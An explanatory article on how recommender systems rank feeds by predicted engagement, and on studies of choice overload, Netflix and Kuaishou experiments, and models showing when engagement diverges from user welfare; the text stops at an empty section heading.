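# Recommender Systems, Attention and Manipulation

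## What recommender systems do and how their effects are judged

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond to them. Recommender systems pick the next video on YouTube and TikTok, the posts on Facebook, Instagram and X (Twitter until 2023), and many of the products Amazon shows shoppers. On a social platform, the result is usually a feed, a scrolling list of posts or videos. Most large feeds are personalised, which means the platform selects items for each user based on data about their past behaviour. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without predicting how the user will respond.

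Some kind of selection is unavoidable. By the 2010s the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026), more than anyone can look through. The dispute is over how to select. Ranking items by predicted behaviour can save people a great deal of searching, but it can also misjudge what they want, change what they want over time, or favour whoever wants to sell them something.

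### One video, from upload to screen

Suppose someone uploads a 40-second video about repairing a bicycle. The platform records its length, its language, who posted it, and usually an embedding, a list of numbers that puts videos on similar subjects close together. Nobody has watched the video yet, so the platform has no responses to learn from. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and one remedy is to show new items to a small trial audience. *X AI Algorithm Update* gives one user's reading of X's published code in early December 2026. According to that user, Mick, a new post from an account with under 50,000 followers can get a trial with strangers at around the sixteenth place in the feed.

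When a cyclist opens the app, the system has only a fraction of a second, too little to run its best model on the whole catalogue. It starts with retrieval, which uses faster methods to shortlist videos that resemble what she watched lately, that people with similar histories watched, or that come from accounts she follows. The system can't show her a video that retrieval misses, even if it would have scored well. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025) describes a lightweight model that selects about 1,000 videos, of which only the top 200 get a relevance score. X's main feed, For You, starts from about 1,700 posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced a single post through the code that X released in 2025 and counted about 35 sources for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

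A larger model then makes a separate prediction for each of several possible responses to each video on the shortlist. Meta's predictions include whether the user will like, comment on, share or hide the video, whether they will watch for more than 30 seconds, and their expected viewing time. These predictions are based on logged behaviour. To predict whether the cyclist will watch for more than 30 seconds, Meta uses, among other things, how many videos of similar length she watched that far, how long other people watched this one, and which videos she stopped watching in under three seconds. If the model's predictions are accurate, videos given a 4 per cent chance of a comment will receive one in about 40 of every 1,000 showings.

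The system combines the forecasts into one score and sorts by it, applying some filters and corrections before or after sorting. X's 2025 code discards posts more than 48 hours old and posts the viewer has already seen. Its default settings multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. A last step adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

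The bicycle video comes up fourth. The cyclist watches 35 of its 40 seconds, does not press "like", and sends it to a friend. The platform logs all of this, together with what it already knew about her and the video, and the record becomes a training example. In the next round of training, engineers adjust the model so that its predictions fit millions of such records better. Her responses therefore affect what she is shown later. The log covers only the videos the system showed her, so the platform has no record of how she would have responded to the others.

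### The scoring rule

Platforms use the word engagement for recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time when they treat it as the measure of success. The usual way to turn forecasts of engagement into a ranking is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here S is the score of one post for one viewer, each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight of that response. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be tested against data, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each response is worth and can't be settled by data.

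Twitter's 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. One extra percentage point of predicted replies therefore counted for as much as 27 points of predicted likes. In August 2026 X published new weights, and the figure for a reply had dropped to 5.0. Take two posts with invented probabilities, and change only the reply weight:

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
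|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a question about parking fees | 4% | 1% | 10% | 0.600 | 0.260 |
| Post B, a photograph of a dog | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.485 | 0.400 |

With the 2023 weights, post A scores 13.5 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.600 and comes first. With the lower reply weight, post B comes first. The order flips at a reply weight of about 9.7. The viewer, their habits and the forecasts are the same in both cases.

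Weights can also be negative. On Mick's reading, the weight that X gives to a predicted tap on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, while the weight for a like was 0.708. Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, so at the December weight, one extra percentage point of predicted "not interested" cancels almost 79 points of predicted likes. Negative feedback already weighed heavily in the 2023 formula, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* presents this as good for users, since a person can improve a feed by spending a little time marking what they do not want.

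When a post's score is a sum of forecasts, a high forecast for one response can offset a low forecast for any other at a fixed rate. Li and Gao propose a different rule, which holds a post's score down until its predicted replies and quotations pass a threshold, so that likes and reposts alone cannot move it to the top.

### From ratings to viewing time

The earliest recommenders relied on what people said they liked. Elaine Rich's Grundy, from 1979, sorted readers into types by their answers to its questions and suggested books. Systems of the 1990s collected ratings and predicted how a person would rate a new item from the ratings of people with similar taste, a method known as collaborative filtering. Most people do not bother to rate items, so their behaviour provides far more data than their ratings. Amazon based its recommendations on purchases, and YouTube in its early years relied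 heavily on the click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when they see it offered.

Around 2011 and 2012 YouTube switched its main target to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature and in YouTube's own statements. The first is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, while watch time was better evidence that a video matched what its title and thumbnail promised. The second is that longer sessions increase revenue by making room for more advertisements. Both can be true, but Gamba and colleagues note that they imply different answers about whose interests the change served. In 2016 YouTube's engineers described the resulting design, which used one neural network to retrieve videos and another to rank them. Both networks learned from what people watched.

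Time spent has remained central, usually alongside other user responses. *What Makes TikTok Tick* summarises an internal TikTok document that The New York Times obtained. According to the document, the company's main goal was to increase daily active users, and the main factors behind that goal were time spent in the app and repeat visits. Publicly, TikTok says it estimates how likely a user is to interact with each video and shows the highest-scoring videos in the feed. Meta predicts viewing time and more than half a dozen other responses. X (2026) predicts the probability of each kind of engagement using a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which it adapted from the Grok language model. It then ranks posts by a weighted sum of those probabilities.

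Outsiders cannot tell what a platform rewards from a list of predicted responses unless they also know how each response is weighted. The X code that Bekavac and Mayer audited contained 30 ranking weights, all set to zero because X kept the working values elsewhere. The August 2026 release did include the weights, and X's head of product said that people outside the company could run the ranker themselves, according to the TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Even so, outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. Weights also go out of date quickly, as the monthly changes to "not interested" suggest.

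### Behaviour, wishes and influence

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from a person's behaviour, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. The two can conflict, as when someone watches prank videos until one in the morning but says in a survey that they would like fewer of them. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences, which can be a poor guide to what users want.

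A nudge changes people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any options or changing prices much. Starting the next video automatically is a nudge because the viewer can still stop it. Manipulation, as a working definition, is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers and lawmakers draw the boundary differently. Autonomy is a person's ability to act on wishes and reasons they would endorse on reflection. A nudge may leave autonomy intact or even help it, for instance when an app reminds people of a time limit they set themselves.

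### Three meanings of "attention"

When media companies say they compete for attention, they generally mean the time people spend in the app, which their servers record. Psychologists often mean what a person notices. A user can scroll past forty posts in a minute and take in six, and researchers find out which six by tracking eye movements or testing memory afterwards. Parents and teachers who worry about attention tend to mean the ability to stay with a task and resist distraction. Researchers measure that with timed tasks or questionnaires, often when people aren't using a phone.

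Evidence about one of these is not evidence about another. An app can take an extra hour of someone's evening without affecting their ability to concentrate the next morning. It could also, in principle, weaken concentration in people whose total hours don't change.

### How a study can show an effect

Suppose a survey finds that people who watch a lot of short videos concentrate worse than people who watch few. The videos may be the cause, but people who already struggle to concentrate may prefer short videos, or poor sleep may lead to both. Researchers can adjust for sleep if they measured it, but not for causes they did not think of.

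Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers give up short videos for a month and which keep watching. Because nothing about the volunteers affects the choice, the two groups start out alike on average in sleep, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate their likely size. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would plausibly produce, the change in viewing is the likely cause.

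Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes one on TikTok in which a new retrieval source raised engagement with the specialised content it supplied by about 4.1 per cent. This is sound evidence of a causal effect on engagement, but the reported results cover only engagement, so they provide no evidence about whether anyone was better off.

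Randomised experiments also have weaknesses. Volunteers know that they have given something up, and a month may be too short for a slow effect to appear. Users of a social platform influence one another, so if half the friends of someone in the comparison group get a different feed and start posting differently, that person's feed changes too.

When researchers cannot run an experiment, some open test accounts and record what the platform shows them, which reveals how the system behaves but not why. Others use simulations. Li and Gao rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranker, calibrated it on about 40 million posts from the 2024 US election, and then changed only the scoring rule. Changing the weights did little to reduce exposure to posts that linked to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. The threshold on predicted replies and quotations shifted exposure away from those posts. The comparison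 isolates the effect of the scoring rule, but the simulated users' traits never change and the ranker never retrains, so it captures only the immediate effect of a new rule.

Studies of concentration, mood and opinion use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations to compare them. They subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's results vary. If daily viewing time has a standard deviation of 50 minutes, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is five minutes a day.

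An effect of 0.1 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it moves a person from the middle of the comparison group to the 54th percentile. A randomly chosen person from the treated group would score higher than one from the comparison group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. An effect of 0.5 moves the same person to the 69th percentile, a change that people who know them might well notice. A small average effect can still matter across a billion users, and it can hide a large effect on a few of them.

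Statistical significance is separate from the size of an effect. It means only that chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed, and with enough users almost any difference is significant. In the TikTok experiment, general engagement rose by a statistically significant 0.0111 per cent, or roughly one part in 9,000. Small studies, by contrast, may be unable to distinguish a moderate effect from none. If a trial with eighty students estimates an effect of 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.4 either way, the result is compatible with no effect, a moderate benefit or a moderate harm, so a headline that the trial "found no effect" would be wrong.

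## How recommendation relieves information overload

Information overload occurs when there is more material than a person can examine well enough to choose from. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, explained in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Many designers of information systems assumed that information was scarce and built systems that supplied more of it, but Simon thought people needed systems that filtered out what was unimportant to them.

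In *Push and Pull*, Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) apply this argument to the internet. They argue that adding information without improving search can make the internet less useful, because people can look at only a small part of it. They measure the value of a list by multiplying each item's value to the user by a discount for its position, then adding up the results. One common discount for the item in place n is 1/log₂(n + 1), which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for third and 1/3 for seventh. With this discount, moving a good item from seventh place to first triples its contribution to the list's value.

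### How much searching a ranking saves

Suppose a site lists 999 films and a viewer would enjoy 19 of them. She reads descriptions in random order until she finds one she would enjoy. When K of N films are good, she reads (N + 1)/(K + 1) descriptions on average, which here is 1,000/20, or 50. At 20 seconds each, that takes almost 17 minutes.

Suppose a recommender moves 40 films to the front, and she would enjoy 10 of them. Even if the 40 are in random order, she reads an average of 41/11, or about 3.7, descriptions to find one, which takes about 75 seconds. Three-quarters of the recommender's picks are wrong and it has missed nine of the 19 good films, but it has still cut her search by more than 90 per cent.

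By the same formula, a bigger catalogue can be worse without ranking. If the site adds 9,000 films and she would enjoy 20 of them, she has about twice as many good films to find, but a random search now takes 10,000/40, or 250, descriptions, which is well over an hour of reading. If the recommender can still put 10 good films among its first 40, her search stays as short as before.

The saving depends on her recognising a good film from its description, which is often hard, and on her stopping the search once she has found one.

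### When more options make choosing harder

A person with a list of good options still has to pick one. Choice overload is the idea that extra options can make people less likely to choose anything, or less satisfied with what they choose. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams in an upscale grocery store. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped there bought a jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who picked from 30 chocolates rated their choice 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who picked from six.

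Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The average effect of a larger set was 0.02 standard deviations towards overload, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Published studies were somewhat more likely to report overload than unpublished ones, so a review of journal articles alone would have exaggerated the effect.

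Effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, and the results varied more than chance would explain. In one experiment, people chose from 6 or 30 pencils. The larger set made little difference when the descriptions covered only one attribute, but it lowered satisfaction by 0.81 standard deviations when they covered six. People who already knew what they wanted, or knew the products well, tended to do better with more options, since they can ignore most of a large display.

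Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, focused on when overload occurs, analysing 99 observations covering 7,202 people. They found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they want to decide with little effort. Once they accounted for these conditions, larger sets did have a significant overall effect. Scheibehenne and colleagues had also tested some possible explanations, including expertise, but found no set of conditions that reliably produced overload.

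The two reviews differ on the overall effect, but both cast doubt on the idea that overload begins at a fixed number of options. For a recommender, the difficulty of comparing the options probably matters more than the length of the list. Overload is unlikely when one option is obviously best, but a recommender that removes the poor films may leave a viewer with several that are almost equally appealing, so the choice may still be hard.

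### Why a longer list of good films may not satisfy people more

Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues tested this with film recommendations in *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems* (2010). Participants chose a film from one of three lists: the five films with the highest predicted ratings, the top 20, or the top five plus 15 lower-ranked films. They then rated how attractive the list was, how hard it was to choose, and how satisfied they were with their choice. People spent longer looking through the top 20 than the top five, and found the longer list more attractive but harder to choose from. These two effects offset each other, so people who chose from the top 20 were not reliably more satisfied.

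A simple calculation shows why the extra films add so little. Suppose a viewer's enjoyment of any film on the list is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and she can judge it in advance:

| | Best film on the list | Second-best film | Difference | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 films | 8.3 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 20 films | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 190 |

On average, fifteen more films raise the quality of the best one by only 1.2 points and make the second-best almost as good. She has more films to compare and more reason to wonder whether she should have picked the other one. With a ranked list the gain is usually even smaller, because the system adds films it predicts she will like less than those at the top.

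In *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction*, Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016) made film lists more varied while keeping their predicted quality about the same, and people found it easier to choose from them. Short, varied lists satisfied people as much as ordinary lists of the top-scoring films, and took less effort to use.

Shopping data also suggest that recommendation lists can be too long. Long, Sun and colleagues ran an experiment with 1.6 million consumers on an online retail platform, reported in *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems*. As the platform recommended more products, the chance that a shopper bought any of them rose at first and then fell. These recommendations were part of retargeting, which tries to bring back people who have already shown interest, so the best number may differ for other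 shoppers.

### What people watch when the recommendations change

People may watch a recommended film because they would have chosen it anyway, which makes the recommendation's effect hard to isolate. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where people rate films and get suggestions. MovieLens does not stream films or sell anything, so it has little reason to promote a film that a user would not like.

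For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. Within each group of three neighbouring films, they randomly assigned one to be available for recommendation, one to appear only in surveys, and one to do neither. The surveys drew attention to a film without recommending it, by showing its title and poster and asking users how much they expected to like it. Films in the recommendation group could appear both in surveys and among the eight "top picks" on the home page, next to a predicted rating.

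The main analysis followed 1,006 users for up to six months. They watched 1.2 per cent of the control-group films. Including a film in a survey raised that share by about 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points. Recommendations therefore had a much larger effect than reminding people that a film existed. They also made users more likely to open the film's details page. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction.

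This is good evidence that recommendations give people information they use. The films had similar predicted ratings before the experiment, so differences in taste cannot easily explain the gap. But the participants were volunteers who had each rated more than 100 films, and their viewing was self-reported.

Netflix offers evidence from a much larger and less specialised audience. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, studied about two million US users choosing among roughly 7,000 titles over 35 days. They built a model of how likely a user is to watch each title on a given day:

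P(title j) = exp(mⱼ + rⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(mₖ + rₖ))

Here m measures how well a title suits the user, judging from what they have watched before, and r is the boost a title gets if Netflix recommends it. The sum covers every title, and the 1 stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day. To separate taste from the effect of recommendation, the researchers used variation in what Netflix showed to otherwise similar users, some of which came from the random exploration the system does to learn. They also checked the model against an experiment that made some kinds of titles more prominent. The model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

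Zielnicki and colleagues then simulated three simpler recommenders. One picked titles at random, one showed everybody the most popular titles, and one used matrix factorisation, an older method that finds patterns of taste in what people have watched:

| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Change in the chance of watching something that day | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
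| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

The last column uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the titles' viewing shares, so it rises when a few titles draw more of the viewing. Netflix's current system got people to watch more than the popularity list did, and spread their viewing over more titles. Moderately popular titles gained most from being matched to the right users. The biggest hits appeal to many people without much targeting, and very obscure titles may be too hard to match.

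The model predicts that engagement would stay at 84 per cent of its current level even with random recommendations. People could still search for a title or continue a series they have started. The loss could be larger in practice, because people would probably trust the recommendations less after a few weeks of random ones. The researchers all worked for Netflix or had been paid by it, and they avoid precise claims about how much the system benefits users. Their results show that personalisation helps people find something they will watch, which may not be something they value.

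Short-video apps are a harder test, since a user may see hundreds of items a day. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in 2022, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The published data cover 27,285 people and 1,186,059 showings of random videos, along with about 322 million ordinary recommendations from a month of use.

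*Are You Really "Watching" Short Videos?*, a student analysis of a 1,000-user version of the data, found that 26.1 per cent of ordinary recommendations led to a long view, compared with 8.4 per cent of the random videos. At those rates, a user goes through about four recommended videos, or 12 random ones, for each long view. The typical recommended video still played for only about 11 per cent of its length.

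Personalisation may not explain the whole difference. The ordinary recommendations came from millions of videos and the random ones from a small pool, which may have contained less appealing videos on average. A fairer test would compare the same videos when the system chose them for a user and when they appeared at random. Gao and colleagues released a version of the data that allows this, with about 1.4 million ordinary recommendations of videos from the random pool.

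### When the list has no end

In Kuaishou's single-column feed, each video starts automatically when the user scrolls to it, so the user doesn't have to compare many options at once. She only has to decide whether to keep watching, move on or leave. This makes choosing easier, but a feed has no natural stopping point, whereas someone looking for one film can stop when she finds it.

Suppose recommendation cuts the number of videos a person looks through to find each good one from 12 to 4. If she wants five good videos, she looks through 20 instead of 60. But if good videos are now so easy to find that she stays for 20 of them, she looks through 80. Better filtering reduces the total only if she watches fewer than three times as many good videos as before.

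Simon's essay anticipated part of this problem. Garden Patch, an online notebook, summarises one of its principles as a rule that each part of an information system should put out less than it takes in. A feed follows the rule when it picks one video out of millions, but it can repeat that step for as long as the user keeps scrolling. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that 7,601 users in a filtered sample of the KuaiRand data watched an average of 7,417 videos in a month, or about 240 a day. The median was 4,623, or about 150 a day. Because the sample was filtered, these people may not be typical of Kuaishou's users, but good recommendations clearly did not leave them with only a small amount to watch.

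Experiments show that better recommendations can increase viewing. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day test with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. Netflix kept some of them on its existing algorithms and gave the others each improvement as it came out. Those who got the improvements played 0.47 per cent more titles per visit, which suggests that they found it easier to choose. They also watched for 0.37 per cent longer in total and tried 1.2 per cent more distinct titles.

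Some of that extra viewing was probably worthwhile. The number of positive ratings rose by 0.57 per cent, and the number of titles people watched for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) rose by 1.3 per cent. But the share of titles that met this viewing threshold fell slightly, as did the share that got a positive rating. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to try some less appealing titles they would otherwise have skipped. They could not establish whether the titles people switched to were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

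Kuaishou found a similar increase when it improved its retrieval step. *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a one-week test with 10 per cent of users, in which a new retrieval model raised watch time by 0.13 to 0.41 per cent in the app's three main settings. Gao and colleagues cite an average of about 128 minutes a day on Kuaishou, so the largest increase would be about half a minute a day. That is small for one person, but companies make such improvements repeatedly, and *KuaiFormer* treats even a 0.1 per cent rise in watch time as satisfactory.

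Spending more time in an app can be worthwhile. People enjoyed TikTok less in an experiment that made their feeds less personalised, so personalisation probably adds some enjoyment.

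## Why clicks and viewing time can misstate what users want

A longer visit may mean a user found more worth watching, or it may mean she found it harder to stop. The platform's logs can look the same either way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model for working out when engagement is a good guide to users' welfare. The model assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform can't observe happiness, so it treats longer visits as a sign of happiness and chooses content accordingly.

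They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. A host who refills it may mean well but could make things worse, whereas refilling a bowl of salad is usually safe.

### Two decision processes in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user's decisions as divided between an impulsive process, "system 1", which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective one, "system 2", which looks ahead. They treat the reflective preferences as the user's actual preferences, so welfare in the model means welfare as the user would judge it on reflection.

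The user goes through items one at a time, and each item has one value for her impulsive process and another for her reflective process. If the impulsive value is positive, she moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise she decides reflectively whether to stay, taking into account the chance that impulse will keep her there longer than she would like.

Four quantities determine what happens:

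| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v̄ | Value | Average worth of an item to the reflective process while she is still interested |
| W | Opportunity cost | What she could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes |
| q | Span | Probability, after each item, that she still has a use for more |
| p | Moreishness | Probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue |

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something out of the items. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings her a net benefit of v̄ − W. After that she has had enough, so further items are worth nothing to her but still cost W each. She leaves as soon as an item fails to trigger the impulse. The second phase therefore lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and it may not happen at all. Adding the two phases gives the average number of items per visit, T, and the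 average net benefit, S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The model also assumes that the user can estimate what a visit is worth to her on average. If S would be negative, she does not open the app, and both quantities are zero.

The platform observes T but not S. Visits get longer if either q or p rises. A rise in q makes the user better off as long as items are worth more to her than what she gives up to view them, while a rise in p alone makes her worse off.

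### When more engagement means less welfare

Suppose an item is worth 3 while the user is interested and costs 1, and she wants five items on average (q = 0.8). The platform then makes its content more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

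Engagement rises at every step until the last, when she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. In this example, engagement peaks at p = 10/11, where she goes through 15 items per visit. Their model offers an explanation for why heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

Content that is more moreish can also be better. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + p. The user's net benefit then increases until p reaches about 0.55, at roughly six items per visit, and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising to about 20 items per visit, where her net benefit is again zero. A platform that tracked only engagement could not tell that it had passed the point where the user benefits most.

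The main theorem covers any range of content a platform might choose from. It compares the content that maximises engagement with the content that maximises welfare. If the first gives users strictly more engagement and strictly less welfare than the second, at least one of two things must be true:

- It is more moreish.
- It has a longer span but a lower value per item.

The second case can arise without any impulsive behaviour. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap may need one short video, but a platform can keep her longer by spreading the same advice over a series. Suppose the time each item takes is worth 1 to her. Five items worth 3 each then bring a net benefit of 10, while eight items worth 2 each bring only 8, so the longer visit is worse for her even though she stays for sensible reasons.

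A further theorem gives conditions under which engagement is a fairly safe target, namely that no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If p is never above a, and the average value of an item is always within b of some figure v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the length of a visit with the content that is best for her. If a and b are both 0.1, v₀ is 3 and the best visit has five items, she loses at most about 1.3 out of a possible 10 or so.

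### Two designs compared

Suppose a platform tests two designs, and each item takes a user 1 unit of time, which would be worth 1 to her if she did something else. Under design A she watches 8 items worth 2 each, so she gains 16, gives up 8 and comes out 8 ahead. Under design B she watches 20 items worth 0.9 each on average, so she gains 18, gives up 20 and ends up 2 worse off. A team that judges the test by engagement will choose B, since users watch two and a half times as much.

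In the model, design B could consist of nine items worth 2 each, followed by 11 worthless ones that the user watches on impulse. But a user who foresaw that a visit would leave her worse off would stay away. Design B could therefore win the test only if users had not yet learned this, for example because the test was short.

A less extreme version of B does not depend on such a mistake. Suppose she watches eight worthless items on impulse instead of 11. She then watches 17 items in total and gains one unit overall, so opening the app is still worthwhile. This version also gets more engagement than A, although A would have given her eight units.

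### How a platform could tell the difference

Other data can help a platform find out why visits are getting longer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting visitors as well as timing their visits. If visits get longer but fewer people come, the content is probably moreish. Break reminders can also help, because the reflective process may take over when one appears. If many users leave as soon as they see a reminder, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

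Platforms can also ask people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. In the model, longer visits are always worse for the user on average if moreishness exceeds span and an item is worth less than twice its cost, and always better if span exceeds moreishness and an item is worth more than twice its cost. Because survey answers are scarce, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to learn where engagement reliably indicates what users want, rather than to rank everything.

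The model shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't estimate how moreish any real platform is. It also leaves out habit formation and assumes the mix of content stays the same throughout a visit. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect the problem in practice. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more consistent from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about those reactions. This is an argument from psychology, not a measurement, although economists have separately documented self-control problems in social media use.

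### What Twitter users said about their tweets

One way to measure the gap is to ask people about the posts that a ranking algorithm picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, covering the page so that nobody saw them in advance. The researchers also collected the first ten tweets from each person's chronological feed. Participants then viewed both sets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

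The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and chronological timelines, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Engagement-based minus chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author expresses hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
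| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. Yet people liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets slightly less, which suggests that time spent is not a good measure of what people want. The increases in anger were much larger, though the ranking also picked tweets that made people happier.

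A chronological feed is an imperfect standard because it reflects which accounts people follow, not which of those accounts' tweets they want to see. Some users might prefer the angrier tweets and have no way to ask for them. Milli and colleagues therefore built a third timeline from the survey answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and took the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based selection, which suggests that the engagement-based timeline contained more anger than users would have chosen.

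The new timeline had a drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It cut hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. The researchers then tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

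The experiment had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it could not show what a platform might achieve by choosing from all its tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm had some influence even on the chronological timeline, since people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

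Northwestern University (2026) reports on a field experiment in which researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological feed with one designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The third feed ranked very frequent posters lower, showed fewer toxic posts, and favoured constructive discussion. People continued to enjoy the platform, so the toxic posts probably contributed little to their enjoyment.

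### Young adults arrange a news feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first spent one minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts and reacting to them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage with the high-quality sources more.

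The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with a type of low-quality news to which they had given at most one coin. Of the 38 people who passed the initial checks, 34 showed a gap. But the test is easy to meet, because sharing the coins equally would give each post 1.25, so giving one coin is hardly a rejection.

Twenty of the 34 then did an interview in which they acted as a recommendation algorithm. Each chose one of three fictional young people, described that person's ideal feed, and then ranked or discarded posts from a set of 15. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. As a baseline, they also compared that feed with random selections.

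The participants' feeds were less similar to the engagement-maximising feed than the random ones were, by about 0.67 standard deviations. If participants had ignored the qualities that make posts popular, their feeds should have been about as similar to it as the random ones, so the lower similarity suggests that they avoided posts that attract engagement. They put more trustworthy sources near the top, and most said their own feeds were more satisfying.

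The study is weaker evidence about what people want for themselves, because it left out the four people who showed no gap and participants were choosing for somebody else. The engagement-maximising feed was the same for everyone, whereas a real platform would have personalised it. Four of the 20 participants produced something close to an engagement-driven feed. Two did so deliberately, one because they thought a company would want people to stay on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which news outlets were reliable.

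### Why people's answers can mislead too

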